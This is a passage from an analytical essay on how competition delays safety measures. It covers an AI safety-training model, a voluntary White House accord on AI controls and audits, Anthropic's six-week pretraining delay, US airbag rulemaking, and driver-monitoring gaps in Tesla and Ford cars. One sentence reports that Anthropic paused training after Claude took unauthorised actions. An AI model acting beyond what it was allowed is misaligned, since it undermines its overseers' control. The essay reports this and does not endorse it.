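where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training. The agency adds *k* training examples of its own and the provider supplies *n*. The exponent ρ lies between zero and one, because the provider's general examples help less with any particular business. The exponent β sets how quickly errors fall as training grows. Gordon and Loeb used a function of the same form for the chance of a security breach.

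If, for instance, ρ is one half and β is one, 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's own. The cost of errors is then *b* ÷ 100, and the agency can halve it by adding 100 examples of its own.

An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from the others. Those captured sales add to its own profit but are a loss to the other agencies, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. If there are three agencies and their services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from zero to one), Tsoy's formulas imply that a given cut in costs is worth about 1.67 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. With β at one, total safety training is then about 29 percent above the level that maximises joint profit.

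In this example, the training is still about 9 percent below the best level once travellers' gains from cheaper services are included, and that benchmark leaves out any direct harm accidents do to travellers. With more agencies, or closer substitutes, spending can exceed this level as well. But each new agency reduces the others' sales, so each has less to gain from lowering its costs, and the level of training that agencies choose for themselves falls.

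With enough agencies, the provider finds it worthwhile to do all the training itself. But it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees, so it still recovers only part of the benefit. The agencies together might be willing to pay for more training, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay for the rest. They make up part of the shortfall by training the model further themselves, which raises the total cost if the provider could have done it for less.

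Tsoy's main model leaves out catastrophes and has only one provider, so there is no race to release a better model first. In a brief extension with several providers, competition lowers fees and leaves safety spending unchanged. This result depends on customers finding it hard to switch, and providers still gain nothing from being early.

The two models are compatible because they describe different kinds of competition. A travel agency has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot from inventing refund terms, but little reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model in a cyberattack. A provider racing to finish its next model may fall behind if it builds that safeguard. Competition therefore encourages safeguards that improve a firm's own costs or sales, and is more likely to delay those that mainly protect outsiders or take time that competitors can use to get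 ahead.

### The White House Accord

Rivals can try to escape the dilemma by promising to act together, as carmakers did with automatic emergency braking. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US President. According to Gan, each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

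1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The Accord is a voluntary commitment with no penalties, and it does not require the companies to publish their audit results. It leaves legislation for later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise problems under competition law.

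If the two carmakers promised each other to fit cameras, each would still save $14 million by breaking the promise. Any fine above that amount would make both of them keep it, provided that someone could detect a breach. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, made a related point two weeks before the Accord in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He objected to comparing outside evaluators at AI companies with bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

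The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop their models, so in Gan's model it would leave the race as it was even if its four layers became law. Audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort or making it more effective, although the labs would offset some of that reduction by speeding up.

Gan's conclusion applies only to speed. The model does not include monitoring or oversight, the Accord's subjects, so it cannot show how well they would work. Controls, audit teams and board committees are a form of safety capacity, and they probably burden a leading AI company much less than slowing down would. A company could keep a promise to maintain them without falling behind, so the lack of penalties may matter less here than it would for a promise to slow down.

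### Anthropic's delay

Two months later, one of the signatories did slow down, at least briefly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken without it.

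Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to allow time to secure the model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

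WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until it has better internal systems for flagging harmful use. This is nearly the reverse of deferral, since a product is waiting for a safeguard. However, the company's existing models stay on sale, which limits the cost of the pause.

Amodei gives two kinds of reason for acting alone. One is the danger: he thinks developers' choices largely determine how risky AI is, and that this stage of its development calls for more care. The other is an answer to the race models. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts good recruits, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete for them. Amodei asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference, and reports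 that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He sees a similar effect at times among customers and in the media. If he is right, restraint has a commercial benefit that Gan's model leaves out. However, the evidence is his own account of his company, and rivals can more easily copy a practice that appeals to recruits than a delay that would lose them their lead.

He also rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

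The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's modelling, in which a six-week pause in Anthropic's pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. Similarly, in Gan's model, a lab that halves its capability research finishes only about four months later because its computing power keeps growing.

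Those 2 to 3 days are the time the world gains before a dangerous capability arrives. Anthropic's security staff would still have six more weeks before the next set of weights exists. That could be useful for a safeguard with a short lead time, but it would hardly help work that takes years.

Some outsiders doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception on that scale. Nobody outside the company can easily settle the question. Anthropic will also decide for itself when to end the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to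 address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Investors did not seem to regard the delay as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought the delay too small to matter or seen caution as good for business, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic had recently raised a record $81 billion in its initial public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karpf had remarked in September that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to make him postpone the offering.

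Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. An earlier pause in some of Anthropic's training, by contrast, followed unauthorised actions by its model Claude (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 1 September 2026). But those actions had happened only months before, and they may have made the company readier to act the next time.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted alone is the clearest example of how rivals affect the decision. Amodei proposes that the law require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, from every frontier developer. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff. A company that believes in the longer wait but fears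 losing its lead would adopt a short wait alone and propose a longer one for everyone by law.

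## Airbags: how a safety rule was postponed for two decades

A law that requires all competitors to add a safety feature at the same time removes the disadvantage of adding it first. But firms that dislike the law can ask for a delay, as American carmakers did with airbags.

An airbag has to inflate within about 40 milliseconds, the time between the start of a crash and the moment the occupant hits the inside of the car. John Hetrick applied for a patent on one in 1952, and in the late 1960s Ford and the parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne showed that the idea could work. Few Americans wore seat belts at the time. The airbag appealed to William Haddon, the doctor who first ran NHTSA, because it was a *passive restraint*, which protects people without any action on their part.

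In June 1969 NHTSA gave notice that it was considering a requirement for passive restraints by January 1972. About 60 rulemaking notices followed, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (White, 1983). The table gives the main dates for the front seats of new cars, mostly from White and Albaum.

| Decision | Compliance date | Main reason for the change |
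|---|---|---|
| June 1969, first notice | 1 January 1972 | |
| May 1970, formal proposal | 1 January 1973 | Makers asked for more time |
| November 1970, first rule | 1 July 1973 | Makers said the technology and factories would not be ready |
| March 1971, revised rule | 15 August 1973 | To fit the change of model year |
| October 1971, new proposal | 15 August 1975 | Makers appealed to the White House |
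| 1975, extension | 31 August 1976 | NHTSA had not settled on a new rule |
| December 1976, suspension | None | The Secretary of Transportation expected the public to object |
| June 1977, new rule | September 1981 for large cars, September 1983 for all | A new Secretary restored the rule but allowed more lead time |
| April 1981, postponement | September 1982 for large cars | Makers were in financial trouble |
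| October 1981, rescission | None | Makers planned to comply with belts that owners could detach |
| 1984, new rule | Phased in from September 1986 | The Supreme Court had rejected the rescission |

### Unready technology and a meeting with the President

Automakers had sound engineering reasons for their first requests for more time. At a public meeting in August 1969, GM described a test in which an airbag threw a dummy the size of a six-year-old backward with lethal force. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz said they could not meet the 1972 deadline. Outside the hall, a Ford engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag, but it did not inflate.

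GM was nevertheless optimistic. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and championed airbags, and in June 1970 the company offered to make them standard in all its cars by the autumn of 1974. The early postponements therefore moved the rule closer to the date proposed by GM, the largest carmaker.

The delay to August 1975 followed a meeting on 27 April 1971 between President Nixon and Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the regulation stopped. John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, objected in writing but was overruled. After negotiating with the carmakers, Volpe let them fit seat belts with an ignition interlock instead of passive restraints until August 1975. In public, NHTSA said the 1973 date would have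 caused severe financial hardship. It cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because none existed.

Most American makers also went to court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court rejected their argument that NHTSA could require only fully developed devices. It accepted *technology-forcing standards*, which require the industry to reach, by a set date, a level of performance it cannot yet meet. However, two of the three judges found the test procedure too imprecise, partly because NHTSA had not properly specified the crash dummy's head and neck. NHTSA did not settle on a better dummy until August 1973.

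### General Motors' 10,243 airbag cars

GM built 1,000 airbag cars in 1973 and had planned 100,000 for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975. In June 1973 Cole suspended those plans, saying that NHTSA had not yet issued a final test standard. After NHTSA issued it, GM offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars. GM could make 100,000 a year, but sold 10,243 in three model years and then stopped.

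By then GM also doubted that airbags were better than belts. Four of its engineers had studied 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims, while lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent if everyone had worn them. But very few Americans wore belts. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, also objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes.

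GM took the poor sales as evidence that the public did not want airbags. In its survey of 475 buyers of 1975 Oldsmobiles, 1 percent said they would have a great deal of interest in airbags at $300, but about a third said so at $100. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1976 that GM and its dealers had discouraged sales, and in 1979 GM's president admitted that the company "didn't really push" the option. A consultancy working for NHTSA later found no lack of commitment at GM and blamed the poor sales on the dealers and on customers' worries. The oil crisis had also cut demand for large cars. The sales figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have bought a cheaper, well-promoted airbag.

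### The interlock backlash

Meanwhile, almost every 1974 model had the interlock and would not start if the front belts were undone. The device got more people to wear them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found that 44 percent of city drivers wore both lap and shoulder belts in cars with interlocks, compared with 8 percent in cars with the earlier warning buzzer.

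The public hated the seat belt interlock. By mid-October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it, and estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Newspapers reported faulty interlocks, and many owners had theirs disconnected. GM and Chrysler had warned that the device might be unreliable, while Ford had promoted it. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement, and the resulting law also let Congress veto any future rule that called for something other than seat belts.

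Albaum thinks the interlock was probably added to the rule to delay passive restraints. If so, it delayed them twice, because after the revolt against the interlock, regulators feared a similar one against airbags, even though airbags require no action from the driver.

### Suspension, revival and rescission

William Coleman, Secretary of Transportation under President Ford, accepted that airbags worked and could be made at a reasonable cost. His department estimated that they would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and add about $100 to the price of a car. But in December 1976 he declined to require them because he believed most Americans would reject them. The evidence for that was mixed. In an IIHS survey, about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that needed no action from them. The carmakers' own poll found drivers less opposed to an airbag law than to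 a law making them wear belts.

Coleman instead negotiated a trial. Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with airbags and GM agreed to have capacity for 300,000, but the makers insisted on a right to withdraw if the government proposed another rule. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one within months, and the trial never took place.

Cost and lead time were still in dispute. Adams's department put front airbags at $112 a car, GM at $193 and Ford at $235. Cole, who had retired from GM, wrote in January 1977 that only a mandate would get passive restraints started. In April he testified that the industry needed six years. Joan Claybrook, who was about to take over NHTSA, recalled that Cole had told her "the boys were really pressuring me". Adams gave carmakers four years, one more than Claybrook recommended. She later said that his staff did not want the rule to begin during his planned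 Senate campaign in 1980, though other NHTSA officials thought carmakers needed the time.

The rule survived challenges in Congress and the courts, but after the change of government in 1981, the new Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened it because of the industry's financial difficulties. NHTSA rescinded it that October. The agency still considered airbags effective, but the makers no longer planned to install them in many cars. In 1977 NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. The makers now planned automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly of a type that owners could detach and leave off. NHTSA could not be sure that the rule would raise belt use by even five percentage points, and it thought so small a gain did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

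NHTSA had thus dropped the rule because carmakers chose a cheap and weak way to comply with it. Insurers sued, and in June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone. Justice White wrote that "not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." The Court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. It ordered the government to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order it to require airbags.

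In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the next Secretary, issued a rule that, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, would be phased in over four years from September 1986. Makers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. The requirement would lapse if, by 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat-belt-use laws that met certain conditions. Many states passed belt laws, but too few of the laws met the conditions, so the requirement remained.

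### When buyers began to want airbags

Most drivers found automatic belts awkward. Within a few years carmakers were moving towards putting airbags in all their cars and light trucks, before any law specifically required them. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new passenger vehicles by September 1998. The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags*, a comment opposing a later NHTSA rule, argues from this that regulation followed carmakers' efforts rather than drove them.

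That description fits the 1991 law but not the whole history. The 1984 rule required carmakers to fit some kind of passive restraint, and the alternative to an airbag was a belt that buyers disliked. The rule also put enough airbags on the road for people to learn about them. Airbags later spread through customer demand in Canada, Australia and much of Europe, but Albaum attributes that demand to good experience with them in the United States.

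The forecasts of economic damage proved wrong. In 1975 GM predicted that airbags would cut new car sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. Abeles, Burke and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, found a negligible effect on sales across the industry, except perhaps in the first year or two. Costs fell steeply as production grew. Carmakers tended to overestimate costs, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs, while government and campaigners often underestimated them. Mercedes and Chrysler, which introduced airbags early, gained a reputation for safety that helped their wider marketing.

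### The people airbags killed

By 1 June 1998 NHTSA had confirmed that inflating airbags had killed 105 people: 61 children, 40 drivers and 4 adult passengers. Thirteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads close to the airbag. Most of the older children were not properly restrained, so braking before the crash had moved them forward. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 3,148 people by then, or about 30 for each person killed. The people saved had been in serious crashes, but some of those killed were in minor crashes that they would otherwise have survived.

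The federal test was largely responsible for the deaths airbags caused. It required a car to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An airbag powerful enough to do that can kill a child or a short driver sitting close to it. NHTSA had chosen to protect unbelted people. In 1970 the safety researcher B. J. Campbell argued for combining airbags with belts, but Douglas Toms, then head of NHTSA, replied that he wanted to protect the 80 percent of people who would do nothing to protect themselves.

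GM and Ford had both reported the danger by 1970, and GM paid for experiments in which airbags seriously injured or killed baboons standing in for children. In 1972 GM reported good results with dummies of three-year-olds after changing the fabric and the speed of inflation. Supporters of airbags came to treat the problem as minor. In 1975 IIHS observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found only 123 in positions where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation. Adams predicted in his 1977 decision that airbags would cause only minor to moderate injuries, which proved less accurate than the carmakers' warnings.

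In March 1997 NHTSA allowed an alternative test that carmakers could pass with less forceful airbags. According to the Mercatus Center, a review of 115 crashes found that the change had virtually eliminated airbag deaths among short women in minor accidents. From November 1997 some owners at particular risk could get permission to install a switch that turned the airbag off. NHTSA then proposed tests with dummies representing infants, children and small women, and issued the final rule in 2000. Meanwhile, carmakers and insurers campaigned for parents to put children in the back seat.

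These deaths are a strong argument against the original timetable. In the mid-1970s, IIHS found that only 7 percent of children were properly restrained, so airbags built to the same test might have killed more children then.

### Do drivers offset the gains?

The economist Sam Peltzman attacked the whole approach of requiring safer cars in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers take more risks when their cars protect them better, because they have less to fear from a crash. Peltzman used accident data from before the 1966 safety law to project what death rates would have been without it, and found that the actual rates were no lower. Some of his figures suggested that regulation had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

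Later research supports a weaker version of this claim. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers responded to safer cars, but that the protection far outweighed the response. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American belt laws in 2003 and found that they reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase among people outside them. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner reached the result least favourable to airbags in 1995, concluding that drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively, which cancelled the benefit to the driver and endangered others.

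Belt laws abroad also saved fewer lives than engineers had expected. At a conference in 1977, researchers reported that such laws had reduced deaths and serious injuries among car occupants by 10 to 20 percent, although 65 to 70 percent or more of people now wore belts. Riskier driving could explain the shortfall, but so could uneven compliance, since evidence from Canada showed that young and night-time drivers, who crash most, were the least likely to obey. Offsetting behaviour is a good reason to discount estimates based on crash tests, but not to assume that the true benefit is zero.

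### Whether this was deferral

Three of the four tests of deferral are fairly easy to apply here. The hazard was well known, since more than 50,000 people died on American roads in 1970. Officials repeatedly proposed airbags, and carmakers opposed each mandate, though GM supported the technology for a time. Airbags came into general use after the 1984 requirement, and buyers' demand then sped up their adoption. Costs fell mainly because carmakers were producing airbags in large numbers, so waiting for lower costs before mass-producing them would have delayed them indefinitely.

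Airbags were not ready in 1969. By 1977 the government had counted 38 injuries of at least moderate severity in airbag cars, compared with the 91 it would have expected without airbags. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but even Coleman, who refused to require airbags, accepted that they worked. The wait therefore looks reasonable until about 1975, but after that it looks like deferral, at least for large cars, which were easier to equip than small ones.

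The benefits were smaller than supporters had claimed. The estimate of 12,000 lives a year included about 3,000 that belts were already saving, so the expected gain was about 9,000. In 1998 NHTSA estimated that airbags would save 3,200 people a year once every car and light truck had them, a lower figure partly because far more people were wearing belts by then. At $112 a car and 12 million cars a year, airbags would have cost about $150,000 for each life saved on the earlier estimate and $420,000 on the later one. The first cost is below the roughly $200,000 at which NHTSA valued a life in 1972, and the second is about twice that value, though this comparison leaves out injuries prevented and inflation since 1972.

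The airbag case shows that a government can defer a safeguard for years after its own officials have accepted that it works. Whenever one objection weakened, another took its place, and each new rule brought a new period of lead time. Cars built without airbags stayed without them, so the harm grew with every model year. Each year of delay would eventually lead to roughly as many deaths as a fully equipped fleet prevents in a year, which is about 3,200 on the lower estimate. The case does not prove that the 1972 date was right or that every delay was a pretext.

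## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

The automation in a partly automated (Level 2) car can fail without warning, so the car depends on the driver noticing in time. A driver monitoring system checks whether the driver is still watching the road. Carmakers have sold cars both with and without good monitoring systems since 2015, and for most of that time no law anywhere required them.

### Why a supervising driver stops watching

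Decades of research in several industries have found that people struggle to stay vigilant when they only monitor automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot make rules, reviewed this evidence in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026). Drivers using Level 2 systems look away from the road for longer, and use phones and screens more, than when they drive themselves. In her speech *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored the traffic than when they controlled it, especially when traffic was heavy.

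Better automation can make drivers less attentive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cadillac Adds Level 2 Highway Autonomy With Super Cruise*, Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute gives the example of a car that needs help once every 200,000 miles, with an owner who buys a new car every 100,000 miles. The owner might face one emergency in two cars, after years of learning not to expect any. Research that the NTSB cites found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system than with an older one from the same maker, because the newer one steered for longer without a break.

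Some inattention is deliberate. A driver whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had been playing a game on his phone. In an IIHS survey, owners of Level 2 cars from three makers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and that they thought it was safer to do so then. The share who felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one maker to 52 percent for another. A maker's design, and perhaps its advertising, therefore seems to affect how much drivers trust the car.

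Much of the resulting harm falls on people other than the carmaker or the buyer. In the two Ford crashes the NTSB investigated, all three people who died were in other cars, and both Ford drivers had only minor injuries.

Homendy cited a 2024 IIHS finding that cars with partial automation do not crash less often than others, which led the institute to class it as a convenience feature. Makers therefore cannot easily argue that selling it early saved lives.

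### Wheel sensors and cameras

The cheapest monitor is a torque sensor, which measures the small twisting forces a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. In an opinion article, *Elon Musk Reportedly Rejected Driver-Monitoring for Tesla Autopilot*, Roy (2018) pointed out that the sensor costs a carmaker almost nothing because power steering already includes one. But it detects only that something is pulling on the wheel, and drivers have fooled it with fruit and water bottles. A capacitive sensor, which detects the touch of a hand, is harder to fool. Roy put its price at under $10, or next to nothing in a car with a heated wheel. Neither sensor detects whether the driver is looking at the road.

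A camera can. It usually sits on the steering column or near the mirror, often with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns each moment to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. In BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, only the windscreen counts as attentive. As the NTSB describes the version in the crashed cars, it worked like this:

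1. A timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the windscreen.
2. After five seconds the car gives a warning, with a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel. In that case the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
4. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

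The timer resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never receive a warning. At 75 mph, the car covers about 530 feet in that time.

BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for mapped motorways and a hands-required mode for other roads. The hands-required mode also uses a torque sensor, which triggers a visual warning after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel.

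Designers have a reason to be lenient, because drivers who find the warnings annoying may stop using the system or look for a way around it. A shorter timer or a stricter reset produces more warnings, including some for drivers who were only checking a mirror. In one study of everyday driving with a hands-required system, drivers got a warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Predictable timers are also a problem because drivers can plan around them. Homendy described a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and fitted other activities into the gaps.

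### What Tesla turned down

Tesla released Autopilot, its Level 2 system, in October 2015 with a torque sensor but no driver-facing camera. In May 2018 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that engineers had repeatedly discussed adding sensors to make sure drivers watched the road or held the wheel, both before and after the launch. Chief executive Elon Musk and other executives reportedly turned them down because of the cost, because they doubted that the technology worked, and because oversensitive sensors might annoy drivers by beeping too often. "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it," one source said. Sources also described pressure to reach a certain profit margin on each vehicle. Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost* quotes the main passages of the report.

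Musk replied the same day on Twitter: "This is false. Eyetracking rejected for being ineffective, not for cost." He added that Tesla's cars were about four times safer than average. Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018) reported that one doubt about eye tracking was whether it would work for drivers of different heights. Tesla said it had explored many technologies and chosen the torque sensor with visual and audible alerts, and that it would keep evaluating others.

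The two accounts conflict less than Musk's reply suggests, since the *Journal* itself listed ineffectiveness among the executives' reasons. Musk also addressed only eye tracking, not why Tesla turned down better wheel sensors. Roy argued that only cost could explain that decision, because nobody doubted that capacitive sensors worked. He slightly overstated the case, since executives may have worried that those sensors would annoy drivers too. But his prices do show that the two decisions involved very different sums. The parts for Cadillac's camera system cost about $630 at retail, or $63 million for every 100,000 cars, though a carmaker would pay less. Capacitive sensors for the same number of cars would have cost under $1 million.

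Even if a Tesla was four times safer than the average car, as Musk claimed, a driver-monitoring camera might have made it safer still.

Tesla had good evidence of the hazard by then. In the first fatal American crash involving partial automation, at Williston, Florida, in May 2016, the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's use of the wheel sensor did not effectively keep drivers engaged. A brief touch could silence the warnings, and the system let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for up to five minutes at a time. Musk said in May 2018 that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users and that the issue was "more one of complacency".

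### Cadillac's camera

GM included driver monitoring in Super Cruise, its hands-free system for motorways, without a rule requiring it. It announced the system in September 2014. It planned to launch it in the Cadillac CT6 in late 2016 but postponed the launch to 2017 (Fortune, 2016). A small camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes with the help of infrared lamps. If the driver looked away for too long, the car gave increasingly urgent warnings through a light bar on the wheel, the instrument panel, the seat and the speakers. If the driver still did not respond, the car stopped and contacted an emergency call centre.

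Fortune's *Automakers Using Tech to Keep Drivers Alert Following Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2017) described other makers' work on the problem, including cameras, wheel monitors and sensors that detected a drooping head. Roy thought that Musk had wanted to be first on the market while GM was willing to wait, and that GM's extra two years of development showed in the product. If he was right, a firm in this kind of race would lose its head start by waiting for a safeguard that took a long time to develop.

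But GM also had a commercial reason that Tesla lacked for including the camera. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so a torque sensor could not show whether anyone was supervising. The camera made it possible to sell hands-free driving. Tesla officially told its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so a camera would have been an extra cost and source of complaints, with no new feature to sell.

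### Tesla's recall and later investigations

When Roy wrote in 2018, Tesla's Model 3 already had a small camera above the mirror. Nobody outside the company seemed to know whether it could monitor a driver, and he doubted it. In 2021 Tesla changed its software to use the camera, whatever its original purpose, to detect inattentive drivers and warn them while Autopilot was on. Older cars without the camera could not get the same protection from a software update.

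After a long federal investigation, Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles and install new safeguards for Autopilot. It installed them through a software update, at little cost per car. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Complaints about inattentive Tesla drivers have continued. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress asked the federal regulator to act on the misuse of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams into a* (2026) reported in June that a Tesla using an automated driving feature had hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman.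 The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This case is less relevant to monitoring, because a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not necessarily prevent such a crash.

Tesla is a strong but incomplete example of deferral under the four tests. By 2017 a rival was selling a car with a camera that tracked drivers' eyes, Tesla knew of the hazard, and its own engineers had reportedly proposed the safeguard. The doubts about eye tracking were more reasonable in 2015, because GM's system, which the company describes as an industry first, came two years later. The evidence is mixed on the remaining test, whether a requirement forced adoption. Tesla turned on its camera in 2021 before any law required it, though regulators were already asking questions.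 It strengthened its safeguards in 2023 under pressure from NHTSA.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021 with both a torque sensor and a camera, so its cars had much of what critics had wanted from Tesla. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed within eight days of each other. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB's findings of March 2026 show that how well a camera monitors drivers depends heavily on how the maker sets it up.

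In San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. The monitoring system recorded his gaze during the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Time |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
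| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road for one second in total, never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. These glances were too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard, but each was long enough to reset the timer. The timer never passed 1.6 seconds, so the car gave no warning during those five seconds. The system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence, although a picture it took two seconds before impact appears to show his left eye closed and his right eye only partly open. Ford had designed the system to detect distraction rather than drowsiness.

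Each of the driver's looks at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices. The danger came from how often he looked away, and the NTSB calculated that he had done so for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

However, the driver had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away, and had gone back to the screen both times. A system that added up his glances would have warned him again, but he might have responded the same way.

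The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol. The monitoring system recorded her looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but its one photograph showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

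Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E, with a phone held upright in one test and sideways in another. Each time the test driver looked at the phone, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera sat on the steering column and pointed at the driver's face, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, the system correctly classed his gaze as off the road. A driver could therefore use a phone in that position indefinitely without getting a warning.

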